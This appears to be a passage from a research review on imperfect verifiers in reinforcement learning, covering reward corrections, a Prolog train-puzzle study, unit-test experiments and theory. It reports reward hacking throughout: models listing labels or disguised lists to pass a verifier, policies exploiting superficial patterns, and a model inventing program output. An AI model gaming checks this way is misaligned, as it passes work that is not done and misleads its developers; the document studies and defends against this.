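A language model used as a verifier can match 180 minutes to 3 hours, but it may also accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report a direct comparison between a rule-based checker and a language model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language model made both kinds of error more often, rejecting 16.2% of correct answers and accepting 33.6% of wrong ones. Error rates vary among model-based verifiers. One reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers on its test set but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

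Huang and colleagues used model-based verifiers to review only the answers the rules had rejected. This raised recall by about 3 percentage points on average and kept overall precision above 98%, because the rules had already settled most cases. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model specifically to verify answers. On the answers the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

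When Huang and colleagues used these verifiers as rewards, some raised the policy's benchmark scores by more than 3 points over rules alone. The verifier they had trained was more accurate than off-the-shelf alternatives on the fixed test set, but the policy gamed it more easily. The policy found superficial text patterns that led the verifier to accept wrong answers, and the reward kept rising after the true quality, as judged with GPT-4o's help, had stopped improving. The fixed test set couldn't reveal this weakness because its answers came from models that hadn't been trained against this verifier. Huang and colleagues then tested a range of verifiers on text with such patterns. Most were easy to fool, and those that write out their reasoning before the verdict did worse than those that classify the answer directly.

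Separating a judge's mistakes from faults in its instructions becomes important for open-ended questions, which have no single reference answer. Developers may write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and have a language model judge which ones each output meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. They looked for the judge's mistakes by giving the same criteria to a panel of three stronger models from different families, and for faults in the rubric by asking strong judges to compare whole answers without it.

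Gupta and Joshi report that both problems occurred in the study. On medical questions, a weak judge credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and missed 6.8% of met ones. On scientific questions, it credited 19.8% of unmet criteria and missed 4.4% of met ones. For example, the judge gave credit when an answer met only half of a compound criterion or contained a passage on roughly the right topic. During training with the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew from 39% to 65%. This share did not grow with a stronger judge. Even so, judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

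The trained models included more of what the rubric listed, but their answers were longer, less relevant and less factually accurate. A stronger judge can't correct this if no criterion penalises false statements. In the previous section's terms, the judge's mistakes make the verifier weaker than the stated task, and the missing criterion makes the stated task weaker than the intent. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their reference panel, which also consists of language models, could share some of the judges' blind spots.

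### The trade between the two errors

The obvious response to a checker that rejects too many valid answers is to loosen it, but a looser checker may accept wrong answers. For example, Xin's checker has a tolerance so that a rounded decimal can match an exact value, and this made it accept off-by-one answers from 10,000 upwards.

Combining two verifiers can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. If the reward goes to any output that either verifier accepts, a correct answer is lost only when both reject it, but a wrong answer gets through when either accepts it. If the MATH-500 figures describe the same outputs, adding the language model to the rules in this way would reduce wrongly rejected answers to below 10.4% and raise wrongly accepted answers from none to 33.6%. Requiring both to accept would keep wrongly accepted answers at none but reject at least 16.2% of correct answers.

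Rejecting valid answers mostly removes useful rewards, whereas accepting wrong ones can reward behaviour that the policy then repeats (see the section on training). *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports such gaming of verifiers that err towards acceptance, using an exact verifier for comparison. That risk is a reason to prefer strict rules when nobody knows how a more flexible judge will behave in training.

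Moving the threshold of a given check trades wrongly accepted answers against wrongly rejected ones, but a check that uses better information can reduce both errors. He and colleagues built tests that raised precision by 11.2 percentage points and recall by 11.0, on average, compared with earlier suites. They added difficult inputs and computed the expected results with several human-written solutions, which had to agree. A simpler change, ignoring a final full stop, recovers valid answers and should admit hardly any wrong ones.

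### Corrections for rejected answers

To reduce wrong rejections, Xu and colleagues propose TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the answers a rule-based checker has rejected. It adds about 6% to the cost of training. They tested it by training two base models, each on 5,000 questions they had selected because the rules were known to reject correct answers to them.

| Base model and reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
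|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules | 58.64% | 72.40% | 44.58% | 31.65% | 51.82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | 68.68% | 73.40% | 43.37% | 32.40% | 54.46% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | 62.65% | 79.80% | 48.19% | 38.04% | 57.17% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV | 69.08% | 80.80% | 53.01% | 37.00% | 59.97% |

The two models gain an average of 2.6 and 2.8 points, but most of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The other three benchmarks may understate the benefit, because Xu and colleagues graded them with the same rule-based checker that TinyV is meant to correct. The method also assumes that TinyV rarely accepts a wrong answer, but Gupta and Joshi point out that its false-acceptance rate is unreported. TinyV is also a small generative model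 of the kind that Huang and colleagues found easy to game.

Cai and colleagues leave the verifier's verdicts alone and adjust how training uses them. They treat the verifier as a noisy channel that turns a correct output's reward into 0 with probability ρ⁻ and an incorrect output's reward into 1 with probability ρ⁺. If r* is the true reward and r the observed one, the expected value of r is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*

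Their *backward correction* recovers the true reward on average. Rearranging the expression gives a corrected reward of

(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

For example, let ρ⁺ be 0.3 and ρ⁻ be 0.2. An accepted output then gets a reward of 1.4 and a rejected one gets −0.6. A correct output, which passes 80% of the time, receives 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, and an incorrect one receives 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. The correction requires both error rates, and it becomes unstable as their sum approaches 1, because the division magnifies random fluctuations.

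The *forward correction* needs only ρ⁻. It reweights each output so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with true rewards. An accepted output gets a weight of ρ⁻ and a rejected one gets −(1 − ρ⁻), which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. A correct output then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and an incorrect one has 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.5. Incorrect outputs become less likely, so correct ones become relatively more likely. The unknown ρ⁺ affects only the size of the step. To estimate ρ⁻ during training, Cai and colleagues send about 10% of the rejected answers to a small language model for a second check.

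In GRPO, the corrections have to come after the rewards are converted to advantages. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO would undo this when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when artificial errors depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, it raised the score by 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method that first estimates how often rewards flip. They estimated these rates from labelled examples and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with learned reward models.

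Both methods assume that the verifier's errors are random. The audits of answer checkers contradict this, since checkers recognise integers much more easily than intervals or sentences. If a checker rejects every answer written as an interval, correct and wrong intervals receive the same reward, and no adjustment based on an average error rate can separate them. The forward correction can still help when errors aren't random, as its gain under format-dependent errors shows. But it failed in an experiment where the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against wrong answers that the verifier accepts and a policy can learn to produce.

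## A case in full: listing labels instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, published in April 2026, examines models that list labels instead of giving a rule. These lists are wrong answers, but a verifier accepts them and a model can learn to produce them. Helff and colleagues counted how often existing models do this, then trained two copies of one model with different verifiers to see whether the verifier was the cause.

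### The train task

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark of logic puzzles that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each puzzle gives the colour, length and other attributes of the cars in a set of trains, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule for which trains go east. A program makes each puzzle by choosing a hidden rule, generating trains, and labelling them by the rule. The 20 difficulty levels run from two trains and a rule with one condition to 32 trains and a rule with five.

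The model writes its answer in Prolog, a programming language for logic. In Prolog, ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", a semicolon means "or", and a word that starts with a capital letter stands for any object. The smallest example in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* has two trains with one car each:

```
has_car(train0, car0).   car_color(car0, red).    eastbound(train0).
has_car(train1, car1).   car_color(car1, blue).   westbound(train1).
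```

A valid answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

The shortcut repeats the labels from the puzzle:

```
eastbound(train0).  westbound(train1).
```

To grade an answer, the verifier adds it to the facts about the cars and runs the result as a Prolog program. The answer passes if the program can derive "eastbound" for every eastbound train and for no westbound train. The list passes because it states the right labels outright.

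The prompt asks for a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body`, so a bare list ignores the instructions. A disguised version keeps the form:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0).
```

Only train0 has car0, so this is the same list with the car's name in place of the train's. GPT-5 gave an answer like this to one problem, joining conditions for cars from car0_1 to car10_1 with "or". GPT-5-mini answered the previous problem with a bare list of trains.

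Helff and colleagues find the disguised list more worrying because it looks like a rule, and they suggest that training may have pushed models to conceal the trick. A simpler explanation is that the prompt requires an answer in the form of a rule, and a model that can't find a rule complies as far as it can. The outputs alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Helff and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't reveal how a model arrives at a shortcut.

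### Renaming the objects

Helff and colleagues check each answer twice to detect the lists. The first check, *extensional verification*, is the one described above. For the second, *isomorphic verification*, they rename every train and car but leave colours, lengths and other attributes alone. In the example, train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, which is still red. They then run the model's original answer on the renamed puzzle. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. They call the procedure *isomorphic perturbation testing*.

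The rule about red cars still works because t1 has a red car. The list fails because it labels train0, which no longer exists, and leaves t1 without a label. The disguised list fails in the same way because no train has car0 any more. The procedure needs only the model's answer, so it also works on models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

The names of a program's objects don't affect what it can derive. An answer that gives the right labels without mentioning any train or car by name will therefore still give them after any renaming, so renaming can only catch answers that depend on names.

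Besides renaming, the software leaves "westbound" undefined in the renamed puzzle. This matters for one of the shortcuts in test code that lukashelff (Helff's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face) posted for the tool, "a train is eastbound if it is not westbound". Renaming alone wouldn't affect this answer, because it contains no names. But with "westbound" undefined, Prolog treats every train as not westbound, so the answer labels them all eastbound and fails the second check.

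### Results for existing models

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers, with one attempt per task. They counted a task as solved only if the answer passed the isomorphic check. The last column below also counts shortcuts, which gives the score each model would have received from the extensional verifier.

| Model | Solved, hardest tier | Shortcuts, hardest tier (of 250) | Shortcuts, all tiers (of 1,000) | Extensional score, hardest tier |
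|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 368 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 | 1% |

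The extensional verifier would have ranked the three GPT-5 models in reverse order on the hardest tier. GPT-5-nano, the smallest, would have come first with 77%, although it found a working rule in only 3% of tasks.

(The paper's text gives 84 shortcuts for GPT-5-mini at high effort and 498 for all models together, while its table adds up to 83 and 500. The difference doesn't affect any of the conclusions.)

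Of the 500 shortcuts, 459 were on tasks in the two hardest tiers. Helff and colleagues conclude that models increasingly resort to lists as rules become harder to find. But part of the increase occurs because a model that solves nearly every easy task has few chances to give a list instead. GPT-5-nano failed to find a rule in about 65 tasks in the second tier, 220 in the third and 242 in the hardest. It gave a list in 37, 147 and 184 of these, or 57%, 67% and 76%, so the share rises with difficulty, but far less steeply than the count. For GPT-5-mini at medium effort, the share was 11% in the third tier and 9% in the hardest.

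The claim about reasoning effort rests on GPT-5-mini, whose shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 83 as it spent more computation on each task. Later results from the same research group at TU Darmstadt, on AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, include three other OpenAI models at three levels of effort:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-5-nano | 70 | 368 | 325 |
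| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 57 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 5 | 4 |

All four models gave more shortcuts at medium effort than at low, but three of them gave fewer at high effort than at medium. This drop may occur partly because extra effort lets a model solve tasks for which it would otherwise have listed labels. But GPT-OSS 120B's lists also fell as a share of the tasks it failed to solve, from 13% to 3%, so solving more tasks can't fully explain its drop. For GPT-5-mini, the same share rose from 10% to 40%. More computation can therefore make shortcuts more or less likely, depending on the model.

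### Is RLVR the cause?

The most ambitious claim in the paper's abstract is that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models that Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR gave any shortcuts, and some of these results are strong evidence for the claim. GPT-4o, for example, wrote valid Prolog every time and failed about two thirds of the tasks, so it had hundreds of opportunities to list labels instead of finding the rule.

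The zero for Ministral-3 14B is weaker evidence. Only 50% of its answers were valid Prolog and it solved 47% of the tasks, so only about 3% of its answers could have been shortcuts. Helff and colleagues also classify the Ministral models as reasoning models without RLVR, which is doubtful, and they don't name the variant they tested. *Ministral 3* (2026), the developer's report, describes an instruct variant and a reasoning variant of each size. The developer trained the reasoning variants with GRPO on mathematics and code, following the recipe in *Magistral* (2025), and trained the instruct variants on example answers and preferences. Helff and colleagues therefore tested either the reasoning variants, which were trained with RLVR and gave no shortcuts, or the instruct variants, which weren't reasoning models in the sense they intended.

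The OLMo models show more clearly that RLVR doesn't always lead to lists. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes RLVR as the last of three training stages for the "Think" models, yet OLMo-3 7B and 32B gave no shortcuts. The 32B model had many chances to use one, since it wrote valid Prolog 98% of the time and failed more than half of the tasks. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had a longer RLVR stage, gave 13 shortcuts. Helff and colleagues interpret this as the model finding the shortcut during continued training, which then reinforced it. This is plausible, but 13 in 1,000 is a small effect, and the longer training also changed other things, such as the share of tasks solved in the easiest tier, which fell from 99% to 81%.

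Helff and colleagues had to presume the training method for the GPT models, because OpenAI hasn't published it. AIML-TUDA's leaderboard lists 56 combinations of model and effort level, with 1,143 shortcuts in total. OpenAI's models, including the open-weight GPT-OSS, account for 1,111 of them, or 97%. Among other developers' models, only OLMo-3.1 has more than three. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 81% of the tasks and gave no shortcuts, while GPT-5-mini at high effort solved 80% and gave 83 shortcuts. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 Mini also gave none.

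Size doesn't explain the pattern well either. Helff and colleagues suggest that smaller models understand the objective less well and so are more prone to shortcuts. But several small models on the leaderboard, such as Gemma-4 E2B and Qwen-3.5 4B, gave only one or two shortcut answers. How OpenAI trained particular models seems a likelier explanation. Perhaps their training included tasks where listing cases earned the reward, though there is no public evidence of this.

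### Two training runs that differ only in the verifier

The training experiment tests the cause directly. Helff and colleagues started from Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, the version of the 7B model just before its RLVR stage. They trained two copies on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each, using Olmo 3's standard RLVR settings. One copy received its reward from the extensional verifier and the other from the isomorphic verifier. They recorded scores from both verifiers throughout each run, each out of 10.

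In the extensional run, the two scores rose together until about step 250, when the isomorphic score levelled off while the extensional score kept climbing. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points. If the reward was all or nothing, about 35% of the final outputs gave the right labels only under the original names. In the isomorphic run, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

The two runs are much better evidence than the survey because they share the same model, tasks and algorithm. They also help explain the zeros for OLMo. The released OLMo-3 7B model went through RLVR on other tasks and never gave a list that passed. A copy trained from the same starting point learned to give such lists when its reward came from a verifier that accepts them. So the shortcut comes from combining RLVR with a verifier that accepts it, not from RLVR alone.

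The experiment used one model and one benchmark, with one run per verifier, so it doesn't show how much the timing or size of the gap would vary between runs. Helff and colleagues also caution that larger models might behave differently.

### Lists that survive renaming

Helff and colleagues conclude that isomorphic verification eliminates shortcuts. It does eliminate the ones they define, but an answer can list the examples without naming them. Suppose a puzzle has four trains with one car each, and the hidden rule is again that trains with a red car go east:

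| Train | Colour | Length | Wall | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | red | short | full | east |
| train1 | blue | short | full | west |
| train2 | red | long | railing | east |
| train3 | blue | long | railing | west |

A model could describe each eastbound train in full:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red), car_len(C,short), has_wall(C,full).
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red), car_len(C,long), has_wall(C,railing).
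```

This lists train0 and train2 by their attributes instead of their names. It passes the extensional check. It also passes the isomorphic check, because renaming the trains doesn't change their attributes. The same trick works with more trains, as long as no westbound train fits one of the descriptions.

Testing the answer on trains the model hasn't seen would expose the list. A train with a short red car that has a railing goes east under the hidden rule, but it matches neither line of the answer. With two lengths and two kinds of wall, there are four kinds of red car, and the answer covers two of them. If lengths and walls are random, each new train with a red car has a one-in-two chance of exposing the list, and the chance that ten such trains all fail to expose it is 1 in 1,024.

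The survey doesn't show whether models write such lists, because any list that passed would count as a solved task. *SLR* offers a hint, in an analysis by Helff and colleagues of errors across many models. About 20% of the rules had eight or more conditions, and 14% of these passed, so nearly 3% of all answers were long rules that passed. Some of these may be attribute lists and others may be clumsy but general rules, but the analysis doesn't separate them.

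The same weakness affects the training experiment. The gap counts only answers that pass the first check and fail the second. The isomorphic run never rewarded such answers, so there was little reason to expect a gap, and attribute lists wouldn't have contributed to one. Helff and colleagues would have to test the answers of the copy trained in that run on unseen trains to find out whether it had learned to find rules.

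Testing rules on unseen trains can make a verifier reject valid answers, though. In the two-train example, "has no blue car" fits the labels as well as "has a red car". The two rules give different labels to a train with only green cars, and the puzzle provides no reason to prefer either rule. A verifier that labelled new trains by the hidden rule would reject "has no blue car", although it is a general rule and meets every requirement in the prompt. Puzzles with more trains leave fewer such alternatives.

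The benchmark has since adopted renaming as its normal check. According to the tool's web page, AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the SLR-Bench data now include both verifiers, the isomorphic one under the plain name "validation_program" and the extensional one under a name ending in "shortcuts". Developers who use the data without choosing between them will therefore probably get the stricter isomorphic check. Ray looks for a verifier's faults before training begins, and describes this as complementary to diagnosing a model afterwards.

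### A similar experiment with code

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found no such growth in an independent experiment. Zhang also trained models in pairs that differed only in the verifier, but the task was to write short Python programs. In each pair, Zhang rewarded one model using the original MBPP tests, about three per task, and the other using a newer suite with about 105 per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on 250 tasks, repeated this with five random seeds, and fixed the main analyses in advance.

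The original tests did reward wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the newer tests and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. But the rate of such errors was as high in the first steps as later, and it hadn't grown after twice as many steps. On new tasks, the model trained with the better tests finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead, and Zhang could rule out an advantage of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Two other small models gave similar results.

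Zhang found that the models already wrote the same wrong programs before training, and that these looked like honest mistakes. This may explain why the result differs from the train puzzles. Listing labels works on every train puzzle, so each success makes the model more likely to do it on the next one. A wrong Python program usually passes the tests of only one task, so there is no general trick to learn. However, Zhang's models were much smaller than the 7B model that learned to list labels, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

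## How training finds and enlarges a gap

Zhang's models kept making the same mistakes at the same rate, whereas the model Helff and colleagues trained listed labels more and more often. Both verifiers accepted wrong answers, so a coverage gap doesn't by itself determine how training changes a model. Moya and colleagues derive the conditions under which accepted errors make up a growing share of the answers the verifier rewards.

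### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya and colleagues divide a model's outputs into correct ones (G), accepted errors, which they call hacks (H), and rejected ones (N). The policy produces these with probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N. Because they assume that the verifier accepts every correct output, two numbers describe the situation:

- acceptance, p = p_G + p_H, which is also the average reward
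- the hacked share, q = p_H / p, which is the proportion of accepted outputs that are wrong

If the verifier accepts an output with probability p, and a share q of accepted outputs are hacks, then the probability that an output is both accepted and correct is p(1 − q). Training raises p, but the reward doesn't depend on q. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share rises from 20% to 40%. The probability of an accepted, correct output falls from 40% to 36%, although the average reward rises by 10 points.

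To study this mathematically, Moya and colleagues replace the noisy steps of real training with *gradient flow*, a smooth path along which the weights always move in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. If a prime marks a rate of change, correctness changes at the rate

p_G′ = (1 − q)p′ − pq′

Correctness rises as the verifier accepts more of the model's outputs, and falls as hacks make up a larger share of the accepted outputs. Proposition 3.1 states that the reward rises while correctness falls somewhere along the path if and only if pq′ > (1 − q)p′ at some moment. A growing hacked share is therefore not enough to make correctness fall. If acceptance had risen from 50% to 80% in the example, correctness would have improved from 40% to 48% despite the larger hacked share.

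### The simplest case

In a simple model, a single prompt has one correct, one hacked and one rejected output, each with its own adjustable score, or *logit*. The probability of each output is proportional to e raised to its logit. Gradient flow raises the correct output's logit at the rate p_G(1 − p) and the hacked output's at the rate p_H(1 − p), where p_G and p_H are the probabilities of those outputs and p is their sum. The verifier gives both outputs the same reward, but training raises each one's logit in proportion to how often the policy already produces that output.

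The log-odds of hacked to correct outputs, log(p_H / p_G), equal the difference between these two logits, so they change at the rate (1 − p)(p_H − p_G). The hacked share therefore grows only if hacks start out more common than correct outputs.

| Start (p_G, p_H, p_N) | Change in log-odds | Change in correctness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | −0.16 | +0.0960 | +0.0992 |
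| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | +0.16 | +0.0032 | +0.0992 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | +0.07 | −0.0046 | +0.0146 |

Correctness still rises when training starts from (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), because the rejected output has a lot of probability to lose and the correct output receives a little of it. When training starts from (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the rejected output has very little to lose, so some of the hack's gain comes from the correct output.

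In the run that starts at (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), correctness peaks at 10.1%, then falls to about 5% by the time the verifier accepts 96% of outputs. Someone who saw only the reward could not tell this run from one that started at (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), where correct answers account for nearly all of the rise in reward.

### Outputs that share weights

A language model doesn't have a separate logit for each output. Every change to its weights affects many outputs at once, and Proposition 3.2 allows for this. For each group of outputs S, let s_S be the gradient of the log of its probability, which is the direction of weight change that makes the group more likely fastest. The log-odds of hacked to correct outputs then change at the rate

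p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The second term in the brackets is *hack bias*. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs, so this term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same. The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive when a change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct outputs, and negative when it favours correct outputs over hacks. The hacked share grows when the sum of the two terms is positive. If hacks and correct outputs change the weights in the same direction, both terms are zero and the share does not change.

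In the three-logit case, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, which gives the threshold of one half found above. Shared weights can lower this threshold. Moya and colleagues tested this with a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which the policy makes one choice per prompt. They used eight prompts with 48 possible responses each, divided equally into correct, hacked and rejected. Each response had four numerical features, and the policy had one adjustable parameter per feature, so it could not raise one response's logit without also raising those of similar responses. The verifier accepted two thirds of responses at the start.

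| Initial hacked share, q(0) | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | rises |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | −1 | +0.2 | rises, then falls |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1 | +1.0 | falls throughout |

The reward rose in all three runs. At q(0) = 0.3, correct responses initially outnumbered hacks by more than two to one, but the ratio of hacks to correct responses increased from the start.

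The rejected responses also affect whether correctness rises or falls. Moya and colleagues kept q(0) at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses. When these resembled correct responses more than hacks, leakage was +1 and correctness soon fell. When they resembled hacks more, leakage was −3 and correctness kept rising. This happens because training also moves the policy away from whatever the verifier rejects. If most of the rejected outputs are honest attempts with small mistakes, this can move the policy away from correct answers too.

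These results are exact only for gradient flow without clipping or a KL penalty. The condition in Proposition 3.2 applies only to the current policy, since the directions change during training. Evaluating it requires knowing which accepted outputs are correct.

### Random errors and Youden's J

Random errors are easier to analyse because the policy can't influence them. A standard summary is Youden's J:

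J = 1 − FPR − FNR

FPR and FNR, the false positive and false negative rates, are the ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ of the reward corrections described earlier. J is also a correct output's chance of a reward minus an incorrect output's chance. With the earlier figures of 0.3 and 0.2, J is 0.5. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves only this difference, so on average the model gets half the signal it would get from a perfect verifier. This ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which adds another factor.

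*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses how a policy evolves under such errors and finds a sharp change at J = 0. When J is positive, incorrect outputs die out, and noise mainly changes how long this takes. When J is zero, the reward doesn't push the policy towards correct or incorrect outputs. When J is negative, the verifier is more likely to reward incorrect outputs than correct ones, and the policy comes to produce mostly incorrect outputs.

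The experiments that Gupta and Joshi review mostly agree. One research group flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. When the group flipped half the rewards, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing.

Several results don't fit so well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though J was 0.4. In a code-generation experiment with J held at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances, so the two kinds of error have different effects even when they are random. Slower learning also becomes a permanent loss if training stops after a fixed number of steps. With a KL penalty, the policy settles at a level that depends on J, and Gupta and Joshi note that longer training may then never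 remove the difference.

### Errors that a policy can trigger

J is an average over all outputs, so it can hide a pattern that a policy can learn. For example, a verifier might reward any output containing "python". If the word is rare, this rule hardly affects J. But right and wrong answers that contain the word earn the same reward, so all a policy can learn from that reward is to write the word.

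Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic verifier errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate any number of these sums and check them exactly, so the researchers could track a model's true accuracy while rewarding it with a faulty verifier. They trained two models for 500 steps and tested them on 500 new sums.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
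| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

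Random errors and systematic rejections mostly delayed learning, and all the models except OLMo with random rejections had nearly caught up by the end of training. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed Qwen, which switched to Chinese. OLMo got past the same verifier by adding repetitive English words that confused the language detector. If a verifier rejects every answer to a class of questions, a model cannot work around this because it gets no signal about those questions.

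Accepting answers within 10% of the true value led to a *plateau*. The verifier soon accepted nearly everything the models wrote, so the outputs in a group all received the same reward and gave the models nothing more to learn from. Their accuracy stayed well above where it started, because getting close to the right answer doesn't conflict with reaching it.

Models rewarded for "Certainly" began their answers with it and then mostly did the sum correctly. Those rewarded for "python" wrote a short Python program and, because they had no way to run it, made up its output. The example that Egashira and colleagues print for the sum above ends with −33.0534, while the correct answer is 79.637. Rewarding "python" also reinforced everything that tended to come with the word, and accuracy collapsed.

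They measure this association with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A* over the outputs that contain t

Here A* is the advantage that GRPO would assign if the verifier made no mistakes. In a group of four outputs with one right answer, A* is 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the others. A word that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.58, while a word that appears only in two wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

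Egashira and colleagues then made 51 different three-token phrases into triggers, with a separate OLMo training run for each. These four are typical:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of outputs before training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

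Phrases that tend to appear in good answers lead to a plateau however common they are at the start, because the model picks them up while learning to do sums. Phrases that tend to appear in bad answers are dangerous mainly when they are common. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its prompt, which contains those words, and never answered the question. "Let me verify" has almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the model rewarded for it learned to answer correctly without using it, so the flaw in the verifier did no harm.

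The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to the results of training. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepts nearly correct answers and restricted it to answers on one side of the true value. The new verifier accepts fewer wrong answers, so it has a higher J at the start, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. Accepted errors roughly balance when they fall on both sides of the true value, but when they all fall on one side, the model learns to aim too high or too low.

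The same verifiers again produced delay, plateau and collapse in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the sums are simple, the flaws are artificial, and a real verifier is likely to have several flaws at once.

### Why some gaps stay small

Zhang's unit tests had a naturally occurring gap that training did not enlarge. The gap did distort the reward, since models trained with the original MBPP tests collected 8.4 percentage points more reward than those trained with the newer tests. Zhang had switched off the KL penalty, so the penalty can't have kept the errors from growing.

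In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the newer tests, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. Zhang could also predict on which tasks this was likely to happen. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and checked how many of those that passed the original tests failed the newer ones. On the 77 tasks this check flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the newer tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

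But the model never converged on a particular mistake. On the task with the most persistent errors, the 55 rewarded programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. Proposition 3.2 may explain why. Rewarding wrong programs that look like honest attempts, and that fail differently on each task, probably moves the weights in much the same direction as rewarding correct programs. Hack bias and leakage would then both be small. Lists of labels, however, look alike across puzzles and nothing like a general rule, so rewarding them would move the weights in a different direction. This explanation is a conjecture, because Zhang didn't measure these directions.

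Zhang's data offer weak evidence of harm. On the 47 new tasks whose tests were leaky, models trained with the original tests scored 1.6 points lower than those trained with the newer ones. But five tasks account for 60% of that difference, and it didn't clearly reappear in the other two model families.

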